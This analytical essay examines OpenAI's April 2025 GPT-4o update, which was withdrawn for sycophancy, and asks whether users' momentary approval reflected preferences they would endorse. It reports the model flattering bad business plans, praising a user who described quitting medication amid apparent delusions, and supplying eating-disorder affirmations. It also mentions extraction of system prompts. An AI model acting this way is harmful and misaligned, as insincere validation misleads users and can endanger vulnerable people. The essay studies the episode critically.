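# The 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback: what users approved in the moment and what they endorsed

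## User feedback and the kinds of preference it records

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had launched the update because the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. It later described the launch as "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One possible explanation for the gap between the users' reaction and OpenAI's later judgement is that people approved of the flattering responses in the moment but would not have stood by that approval on reflection. Whether this explanation fits depends on how ratings are used in a chatbot's training and what kind of preference they record.

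### How ratings shape a model

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This training alone does not make the model an assistant, because the most likely text to follow a question on a web page may be another question or an insult. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting web text is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Companies therefore train the model further, in a phase called post-training.

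Post-training usually starts with people or existing models writing good responses to a range of prompts, which developers then train the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, and each response gets a numerical score, called a reward signal. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many thousands of prompts, these small adjustments change the model's habits, including habits of tone that nobody intended to teach.

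Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and then ranked a language model's outputs. The researchers used these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Its predictions then served as the reward for training the language model on about 31,000 prompts that no person had labeled. Contractors preferred the responses of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. But the final stage of training rewards predicted approval, and no person reads most of the responses that earn a high score.

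Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and they could not see the circumstances in which a real user would read a response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took these limits as a reason to learn from users directly. Working at Meta, they trained a reward model on "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. ChatGPT's nearest equivalent is thumbs feedback, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on single responses. There is a decent case for using such clicks, because the people who click are asking their own questions and a thumbs-down, as OpenAI observed, usually means that something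 went wrong.

Companies combine several signals. Among the things OpenAI tries to reward are correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' liking for the answer, and agreement with the Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the developers give it. The weights can decide which of two responses wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid response scores 0.8 on a company's main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering response scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 the candid response wins, 0.76 to 0.63. If the developers shift the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one wins, 0.72 to 0.64, although neither response has changed and the main signal still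 favours candour.

Han and colleagues ran a real version of this. They trained three models, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and setting the weight on the predicted Love Reaction to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with Meta AI users, the rate of Love Reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. The models' tone became more "positive and bubbly", and their helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight increased. The April update to GPT-4o also added a reward signal from thumbs feedback. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery, but it did not disclose what that signal was or any of the weights.

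### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user beyond what the facts or the merits warrant. It can be factual, as when a chatbot agrees with a user who says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. It can also be social, where there is no fact to look up. For example, a user plans to put all her savings into a restaurant, with no budget and no experience of the trade, and the chatbot calls the plan inspired and tells her to trust her instincts. According to OpenAI, the model in the April update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

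On this definition, sycophancy is a mismatch between a response and its subject. Warm praise for a good plan is not sycophantic, and a user's pleasure at a response does not show whether it is. Some writers include the cause in the definition. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits the quirks of its evaluators to look better without becoming better. That may well be how the behaviour arises, but it is a claim about training that needs its own evidence. The definition by merits leaves the cause open. It also allows for a user who likes a sycophantic response, knows that it is sycophantic, and wants more.

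### Revealed, stated and endorsed preference

A woman who smokes a pack a day wants to quit, but she still buys cigarettes every evening. Someone who saw only the purchases would infer that she prefers smoking to not smoking. This is her revealed preference, the one an observer infers from what she chooses or does. Her stated preference is the one she reports when asked, such as when she tells a survey that she would rather stop. Her endorsed preference is the one she stands by on informed reflection, when she knows the risks and what withdrawal is like, and has thought about what cigarettes give her as well as what they take. Her welfare, which includes her health, is how well her life goes for her, whether or not anyone measures it by her preferences.

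Millions of people smoke but want to quit. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a 2022 national survey of American adults and found that 67.7% of smokers wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, while only 8.8% had recently succeeded. Smokers' behaviour is evidence of both preferences, because trying to quit is behaviour just as much as buying cigarettes is. The survey answers are also self-reports, which VanFrank and colleagues warn may lean towards what respondents think they ought to say.

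A person's choices can conflict even when she makes no mistake about the facts. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008), a paper on the economics of saving, showed this with a calculation that also applies to quitting smoking. Suppose quitting brings 4 units of discomfort on the day and 6 units of benefit afterwards, and the smoker gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. When she plans a week ahead, both the discomfort and the benefit are in the future, so quitting is worth −½·4 + ½·6 = 1, and she resolves to do it. On the day, the discomfort counts in full, so quitting is worth −4 + ½·6 = −1, and she smokes. An observer would therefore find a different revealed preference depending on when he looked.

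In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. For economists who follow him, purchases cannot misrepresent a person's preferences, because there is no separate preference behind them. Most economists have not gone that far. Beshears and colleagues hold that behaviour reflects both what people really want and their errors, impulses and inattention, and that it would be strange to work out somebody's real interests without consulting her own view of them. They call the preferences that represent those interests "normative preferences", a term that conflates endorsed preference with welfare, though the two can differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes what a person would want if she were rational and informed from what is objectively best for her, and notes that a fully informed person can still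 want things that harm her. A smoker who has read the studies, thought it over and decided that she would rather smoke has an endorsed preference to smoke, but smoking may still shorten her life.

### What a company can observe

A chatbot company sees none of this directly. It sees clicks, visits, payments and messages, at different distances from the response that prompted them.

| Signal | When the user gives it | What the user does | Which preference it can show |
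|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs feedback | On reading one response, or soon after | Rates that response | Momentary approval or disapproval; a stated evaluation, with no second option in view |
| Side-by-side choice | On reading two responses to the same prompt | Picks one | A preference between the two at that moment, revealed by the pick; a stated one if the user is only answering a question |
| Return visits | The next day, or over the following weeks | Uses the chatbot again | A revealed preference for using it over whatever else was at hand; habit or need can produce the same pattern |
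| Subscription | At sign-up and at each renewal | Pays, keeps paying or cancels | A revealed preference that costs money; weaker evidence where renewal is automatic |
| Public complaint | At any time, often after many conversations | Objects in her own words | A stated preference, perhaps an endorsed one if she has compared and thought; only from people who care enough to write |
| Later survey | Days or months afterwards | Answers the company's questions | A stated preference; evidence of an endorsed one if respondents know how the advice turned out; evidence on welfare if it asks about their lives |

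Writers on AI often class all clicks as revealed preference, although opening a link and rating a response are different acts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), for example, describes giving users what their choices, or "clicks", suggest they want, and rightly cautions that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values. Someone who opens a link chooses it over other things she could have opened, whereas someone who gives a thumbs-up judges a response she has already read. Gabriel describes the revealed-preference approach as relying on behaviour rather than expressed opinion, and a thumbs-up is an opinion expressed by clicking. The term "revealed preference" therefore fits a return visit well enough but thumbs feedback only loosely.

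A thumbs-up also doesn't record a preference in the strict sense, which is comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an evaluation of one thing relative to another, unlike "good", which applies to a single item. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering response on Monday and to a blunt one on Tuesday has not told anyone which she prefers. Companies get a comparison by running an A/B test, in which some users receive a new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one. But each group rates only the version it received, so even if the new version collects more thumbs-up clicks, possibly no single person has weighed one against the other. A side-by-side choice does record a user's own comparison, though the user still makes it within seconds or minutes of reading.

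Few users click feedback buttons. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a Love Reaction, and that these cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way of ending a conversation. They also compared clicks with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A thumbs-up ratio 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 5% higher odds of staying, and the same difference in Love Reactions went with 8% higher odds. Han and colleagues call these correlations strong, but for a user with an even chance of staying, 5% higher odds means a chance of about 51%. Ratings and return visits move in the same direction, but a company could learn rather little from ratings alone about which users were coming back.

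Return visits would not settle what is good for users either, since people also return to things that harm them, such as cigarettes. Ouyang and colleagues made the same point about businesses that build on OpenAI's models, noting that a business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which is not necessarily what those people want. Beshears and colleagues list conditions under which people's choices are a poor guide to their interests, including passive choice, where people stay with an option somebody else has set, and limited personal experience. Both plausibly apply to a default chatbot, because many users will take the model they are given, and flattery about a bad plan may do no visible harm for months.

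In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation of the April update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later feedback is closer to an endorsed preference only if the user has learned something in the meantime. Beshears and colleagues cite evidence that new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and they conclude that experienced choices deserve more weight. Card holders can learn from a late fee because it appears on the next statement, but the restaurant owner in the earlier example may never connect her losses with a chatbot's encouragement. In that case, her rating a year later will be no better informed than her rating on the day.

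OpenAI's A/B tests draw on thumbs feedback, side-by-side choices and usage data. For the April update, the company reported only that the results indicated that users who tried the model liked it. That could mean they clicked thumbs-up more often, chose its responses more often in side-by-side comparisons, used it more, or some combination of these, and each would be evidence of something different.

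## What happened in April 2025

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. The name stayed the same each time, so users could open the app and find that GPT-4o had a different manner.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March 2025, describing it in its *Model release notes* as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". Another update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI internally called the March version GG and the April version HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

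### From launch to rollback

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI shared no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle. It later listed the lack of detail in its release notes among its mistakes.

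The same day, someone on X told Altman that GPT-4o had been feeling "very yes-man like lately", and he agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on the Saturday that he also conceded that the model "glazes too much" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery). The word "lately" suggests that the user was complaining about more than a few hours with the new version.

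Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots on X and Reddit. *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, included a list of titles of top-ranking Reddit posts from the previous 12 hours. One was "Is ChatGPT love bombing me?" Another was a warning that the model had needed fewer than six messages to decide that its user was a prophet sent by God. OpenAI was monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should.

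Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. OpenAI did not publish the wording, but a user known for extracting such text obtained both versions, and Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote on X that the original message had had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". Willison added in an update, however, that OpenAI had since confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

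Altman's best-known remark on the episode, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", dates from the same Sunday, although accounts differ. The Star gives 27 April, and the technology site BGR places the post late on Sunday, about 48 hours after the launch announcement. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) dates the remark to a Friday, but may have confused it with Altman's reply to the yes-man complaint, or with 2 May, the Friday on which OpenAI published its longer explanation. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the remark without a date but described a Tuesday afternoon post as coming "hours later", which would put the remark on Monday night or Tuesday. The best evidence is VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over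 AI sycophancy and flattery* (2025), which quoted the post in full and dated it to "late last night". The article came out on Monday 28 April, which rules out Tuesday.

On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI made the decision on Sunday, and that on Monday the ChatGPT teams met in an impromptu war room at the San Francisco headquarters to try to work out what had gone wrong. On Tuesday 29 April Altman announced that all free users were back on the old model and that paying users would probably follow later that day. OpenAI published its first explanation the same day and a longer one on 2 May. Apart from the people in the earlier A/B tests, nobody had used HH for more than about five days.

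### What the model wrote

Many of the episode's best-known outputs came from people who were testing or mocking the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another user posted on Reddit ChatGPT's response to a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan genius and, according to the post's title, recommended putting $30,000 into it. The reply, which Willison quoted, also credited the user with thinking through production, safety and marketing.

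*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies two more made-up scenarios. In one, a user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT answered that this was not "wrong". In the other, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and the model supplied them.

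The story of the user who stopped taking medication combines two separate cases. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, by Gerken for the BBC, describes a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop and had replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey." The evidence is the user's own account, and OpenAI declined to comment on the case. In the other case, @AISafetyMemes, an X account that often criticises AI, posted a message in the voice of someone who said they had given up medication and left their family, who were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the writer's strength and courage and said it was proud.

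VentureBeat presented the radio-signals message as an example prompt. Three months later, Georgetown Law listed it among user reports without mentioning that a commentary account had posted it as an example. VentureBeat dates the post to Monday 28 April, the day after the system prompt was changed. If the exchange took place that day, the new instructions did not prevent such a reply.

A reply to a test prompt is still evidence of how the model behaves. If the screenshot is genuine, ChatGPT congratulated a user whose message described what looked like psychosis and gave no sign of being a test. But one test cannot show how many people in that state wrote to ChatGPT that week, or how it usually answered them. The screenshot may also leave out earlier messages, saved memories or the user's own instructions that could have shaped the reply.

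Some reports came from ordinary use. Nolan recounts that the author Tim Urban pasted chapters of a manuscript into ChatGPT for feedback and wrote that he now felt "like Mark Twain". VentureBeat quotes a user whose non-technical sister was struggling to trust ChatGPT because it validated everything. It also quotes a Reddit user whose friend asked for help with a relationship and was told that all the friend's negative thoughts were correct and the couple should separate. These last two reports are second-hand, but neither the sister nor the friend appears to have been deliberately testing the model.

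People who test a chatbot with an idea they know is bad, such as a cafe for soggy cereal, can tell that any praise for it is unearned. Someone with a real business plan often asks because she doesn't know whether it is good, so she may take the same praise as useful news. Many of those who ridiculed HH in public could therefore recognize unearned praise that users in an A/B test, asking their own questions, could easily have missed.

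### The decision to launch

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each trained slightly differently. The company picked a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested these on some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

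This fills part of the gap in OpenAI's own account of the tests. Users preferred the responses of HH, the flattering version, and were more likely to return to it daily. Their preference for its responses may have been only momentary approval, but their daily return suggests a revealed preference for using it. Neither the company nor the employees gave the size of either advantage.

By April 2025, the rate at which users came back each day or week had already become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company had hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023, which was controversial among colleagues who did not see why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that OpenAI pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

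HH had also done well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts without live users. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and some researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

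The omission surprised some AI experts because the problem was well known in the field. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* traces the label to Ajeya Cotra, an AI research analyst who in 2021 used "sycophants" for models that tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Without such an evaluation, HH could get good scores with almost any amount of flattery.

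The warning came from experienced model designers at OpenAI, who talk to each new version before launch in what the company calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI, some of them felt that HH was slightly "off", but sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged", partly because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more definite objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem, which the reporters call sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the testers had already identified the behaviour that users would complain about days later.

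The update had done well on every measure, and OpenAI launched it despite the subjective objections, citing positive signals from users. But the A/B results would have looked much the same whether or not Model Behavior was right, because users who enjoy unearned praise also produce good results. The decision was still defensible in one respect, since a few specialists' dislike of a chatbot's tone is a weak reason to overrule the users if the tone is supposed to please them. OpenAI has since promised to let such qualitative concerns block a launch.

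### Disagreement over the cause

On 29 April, OpenAI briefly blamed short-term feedback. It gave a longer and more tentative explanation on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the shift towards sycophancy once they were combined. It gave the new reward signal from thumbs feedback as an example, and thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

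Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries were much firmer about the cause. They wrote that teams at OpenAI had examined what went into HH and "discovered the culprit": the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. The reporters do not say which employee or document was the source. They had conducted many interviews and may have learned the outcome of an investigation that was still running on 2 May, or they may have reduced a mixed finding to its largest part.

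Other writers had dropped OpenAI's qualifications much sooner. On 30 April The Decoder attributed to OpenAI the view that thumbs-up signals had too much influence, although the day before OpenAI had mentioned thumbs feedback only as one kind of signal it uses. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI's later statement that "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" directly after the sentence about thumbs feedback. It leaves out the opening words, in which OpenAI said that it believed this and was speaking of the changes "in aggregate", so the company appears to blame thumbs feedback alone.

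In November, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarised the Times investigation as finding that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do write that the company "turned a dial" that made usage go up. But in their account of HH, OpenAI used return visits to help choose among candidates it had already trained. They do not report that training itself rewarded return visits.

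Users' approval could therefore have shaped HH at two points. During training, the thumbs signal favoured responses that users were likely to rate well. After training, the A/B tests favoured the candidate that users liked best. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, blamed the testing, calling this kind of behaviour "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls" in a post quoted by VentureBeat. "Inevitable" is too strong, since OpenAI could have rejected the winning candidate. But if he is broadly right, removing the thumbs signal would not have been enough, because the tests could still have favoured the most flattering of the remaining candidates.

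A direct check would be to retrain HH without the thumbs signal and compare the sycophancy of the two versions. OpenAI has not reported doing so. By July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, it had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The thumbs signal could still have contributed even though OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually. If the tests of the individual changes also lacked a measure of sycophancy, a change that made the model more flattering could have passed as an improvement.

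The thumbs signal was new in this update, and OpenAI thinks it contributed to the sycophancy. One could plausibly infer that it was the main cause, but the version OpenAI restored gives some reason for doubt.

### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI described the restored model only as the previous version of GPT-4o, with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, from late March. That fits OpenAI's release notes, which list no other GPT-4o update between 27 March and 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024, but OpenAI had already replaced that version by late March, so GG is better supported.

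The rollback returned hundreds of millions of people to GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman had just complained that the last "couple" of updates had made the model's personality sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among those updates. Soon after the rollback, Vox's *When an AI tells you you’re perfect* (2025) recalled that people had already found the late-March update excessively flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back any further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

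This complicates the argument about the cause. If thumbs feedback first became a reward signal in HH, something else must have made GG flattering, and HH may have exaggerated an existing tendency. The timing is somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI's first post describes learning from thumbs feedback as part of how the company generally shapes its models.

GG was already in service, so users in the A/B test were presumably comparing HH, a very flattering model, with a somewhat less flattering one. HH's win therefore does not show how either model would have fared against a candid one. The rollback shows that OpenAI found HH's degree of flattery unacceptable, but it evidently accepted GG's, at least for a while, in exchange for better mathematics and code.

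### What one case can show

OpenAI has not published the A/B data, so nobody outside the company knows how many people took part, how long the test ran, or by what margin HH won. Users would count as preferring HH whether it won 70% of side-by-side choices or 52%, though at 52% nearly half of the choices would have gone against it.

The public complaints show that some users objected strongly, but they came from a small and unrepresentative group and don't measure what most users would endorse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the outcry to OpenAI's "most vocal users". The Star mentions dozens of people sharing examples on the ChatGPT subreddit, out of some 500 million weekly users, and several of the critics in VentureBeat's report are technology executives or accounts that comment on AI. Users who enjoyed the new tone had little reason to post screenshots of it.

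OpenAI had better evidence, since it watched usage and feedback from the whole user base that weekend, but it has not released the figures. What it has disclosed is consistent with two possibilities. Thumbs-down clicks may have risen sharply once everyone had HH, which would mean that the test users were unrepresentative or their approval soon wore off, and that the company was following its users' ratings when it withdrew the model. Or the ratings may have stayed favourable, and OpenAI withdrew a model that most people were still enjoying.

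The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that people tire of flattery. She compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 reformulation of Coca-Cola that did well in taste tests but angered customers. In a post that Nolan quotes, she wrote that flattering answers probably win side-by-side comparisons, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. On this view, people can turn against a flattering chatbot without reflecting on it. The reported rise in daily return counts is some evidence against her guess, since regular users of HH during the test would have seen its flattery repeatedly, and they still came back more often. But the test may have been too short for them to tire of it.

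More importantly, the case does not directly show that users approved of flattery they would not have endorsed, because the people who liked HH in the test and the people who denounced it online may have been entirely different people. None of the published accounts of that week follows a user who enjoyed the flattery at first and rejected it after learning more or thinking it over. The episode shows that users disagreed with one another and that OpenAI's metrics conflicted with its expert testers' judgments, but a change of mind within one person has to be inferred. HH was also in general use too briefly for most people to find out how its advice had turned out.

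## Which standard OpenAI appealed to

OpenAI's tests indicated that users liked HH, but the company still called the launch a mistake. Unless users' ratings collapsed after the launch, which OpenAI has not claimed, it was judging the model by something other than their approval. It gave its reasons in two posts, on 29 April and 2 May 2025, and returned to the subject in August. These public statements, made after an embarrassing week, show how OpenAI justified the rollback, but its managers may have had other reasons for ordering it.

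### The reasons in the two posts

OpenAI appealed to several standards in its April and May posts, without noting when it moved from one to another. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a user who knows that her chatbot flatters her, has thought about it, and still wants it to. Only some of OpenAI's complaints would still apply to her chatbot.

| Standard | OpenAI's words | Post | Does it depend on what users prefer? |
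|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term satisfaction | "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" | 29 April | Yes; users' own later contentment is the measure |
| Honesty | "overly supportive but disingenuous" | 29 April | No; a user can welcome an insincere response |
| Distress | "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress" | 29 April | Not directly; distress is an experience, though one that people usually want to avoid |
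| Trust | "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it" | 29 April | Partly; users' confidence is their own attitude, but whether the chatbot deserves it is not |
| Model Spec | "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages" | 2 May | No, except that a user can switch the rule off |
| Safety and welfare | "aligning model values with people's welfare" | 2 May | No, unless welfare simply consists in getting what one wants |

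In its promise about satisfaction, OpenAI treats the fault in HH as one of timing. The company wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. By this standard, it consulted the right people, and its only mistake was asking them too early. The update would have been a success if users had stayed happy with HH for years.

"Disingenuous" is a different complaint. Between people, it means that a speaker pretends to hold an opinion she doesn't. Philosophers dispute whether a language model holds opinions, but anyone can test a version of the charge by showing the model the restaurant plan from the earlier example twice, once as a stranger's proposal and once as the user's own dream. If the verdict changes, at least one of the answers does not reflect the plan's merits, however much the user enjoyed it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o became disingenuous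 "as a result" of the company's focus on short-term feedback. That explanation involves users' preferences, but disingenuousness is a fault whatever users prefer.

Distress is an odd complaint to make about a model that test users liked. It fits the people who found the flattery creepy, but not a user who was delighted when ChatGPT praised a bad plan. In the second post, OpenAI also raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. A user can be harmed in all of these ways while being content with the conversation. OpenAI also wrote of "people's welfare", which is broader than the welfare of users. The friend whom ChatGPT told to end a relationship had a partner, who could also be harmed by bad advice. A standard based only on the user's preferences, even well-considered ones, would leave the partner out.

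Flattery could plausibly strengthen a user's trust in ChatGPT until she notices it. The non-technical sister in VentureBeat's report had noticed, and she trusted ChatGPT less as a result. But a chatbot that flatters doesn't deserve trust about the merits of a plan, even if no one notices the flattery.

OpenAI changed its emphasis between the two posts. The longer one never mentions satisfaction, long-term or otherwise. In it, OpenAI wrote that user feedback was critical but that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". If approval were itself the standard, there would be little to interpret, so the company was treating users' clicks as evidence of something else, which in this post was mostly safety and welfare. OpenAI explained the change by saying that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year before,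 and that it owed them more care because so many now depended on one system for guidance.

### The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy

On 11 April, two weeks before the update, OpenAI (2025) published the version of the Model Spec that was in force when the update was released. Its section "Don't be sycophantic", which sits among the rules on honesty, says that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time. OpenAI had set this standard before it had a rollback to explain. In February, The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic* had already reported on a 63-page version of the document.

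OpenAI wants the model to give the same facts however the user phrases a question. The model may acknowledge or sympathize with a user's opinion, but should not change its stance "solely to agree with the user". When users ask for a critique of their work, the model should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The neighbouring rule on honesty also forbids white lies. If a user admits to cheating on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, the model should not say it is sure she will.

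The examples show that OpenAI tolerates a good deal of warmth. In one, about a haiku on eating a McRib in a hotel room, OpenAI marks a friendly, approving reply as a violation because it does not mention that the poem ignores the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The recommended reply mentions the pattern but also praises the poem's "unique and evocative moment", which a stern critic might call flattery too. In another example, a user calls a definition of the electoral college "kind of bad". OpenAI labels a reply that calls the definition great "Sycophantic", and one that ends up agreeing with the user "Not constructive". It may have swapped the labels by mistake. If it did not, it counts unqualified praise as sycophancy even when the praise contradicts the user.

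*SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow their developers' published specifications, cites the April update as behaviour that OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits. OpenAI's own phrase, "explicitly discourages", is more accurate, because the rule is a default. OpenAI gives each rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. In April 2025 the levels, from highest to lowest, were platform, developer, user and guideline. Developers and users could not override platform rules. The sycophancy rule was at user level, so a user could switch it off, but only with an explicit instruction.

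Users can override guidelines implicitly. A request for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly allows the model to swear. But if a user shares a poem and sounds fragile, the model may flatter her only if she explicitly asks it to, with something like "just tell me it's wonderful". Her request is a stated preference, and the model need not find out whether she has thought about it or will be glad of it tomorrow. So the override doesn't depend on an endorsed preference either.

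Developers, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models, outrank users and can override the rule as well. In one of the Model Spec's examples for the rule against lying, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to claim ignorance or deflect if users ask whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI marks Fred's evasive answer as compliant, though it warns that misleading people may break its separate usage policies. By the same logic, the maker of a companion app could tell the model to flatter users who hadn't asked for it.

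OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since, most recently on 18 August 2026. Its release notes describe no change to the sycophancy rule, although they mention small unspecified edits. The August revision clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to factual sycophancy. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still listed avoiding sycophancy among the defaults that users and developers can override, alongside honesty and objectivity. The company explained there that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness and objectivity because they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

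In the version of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) also promised that personalization in ChatGPT would never override a principle above guideline level. ChatGPT's memory might hold a year of evidence that a user responds well to praise. If the sycophancy rule is still at user level, as its place beside honesty suggests, that evidence does not permit the model to flatter her, but a single typed request for flattery does. OpenAI's rules therefore give more weight to what a user says she wants than to what her behaviour reveals.

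HH's breach of the Model Spec can't fully explain the rollback. OpenAI acknowledged in the document that its models did not yet fully follow it, and it restored GG even though GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI also wrote in 2026 that it treats training a model to contradict the Model Spec as a serious bug, which it fixes by adjusting either the behaviour or the document. In principle, it could have kept HH and relaxed the rule. Its reason for not doing so must come from whatever justifies the rule, such as trust, honesty or welfare.

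OpenAI left another standard out of its posts. One of the three goals at the start of its Model Spec is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". The rollback began after a weekend of public ridicule, as one would expect from a company with that goal. It is only an inference that reputation influenced the decision, and OpenAI could also have been sincerely concerned about the flattery.

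### Long-term and endorsed preferences

OpenAI's contrast between short-term feedback and long-term satisfaction differs from the contrast between momentary approval and endorsed preference, although it sounds similar. "Long-term" describes when or for how long someone holds an attitude, while "endorsed" means that they came to hold it through informed reflection. A preference can therefore last for years without being endorsed, or be endorsed only briefly.

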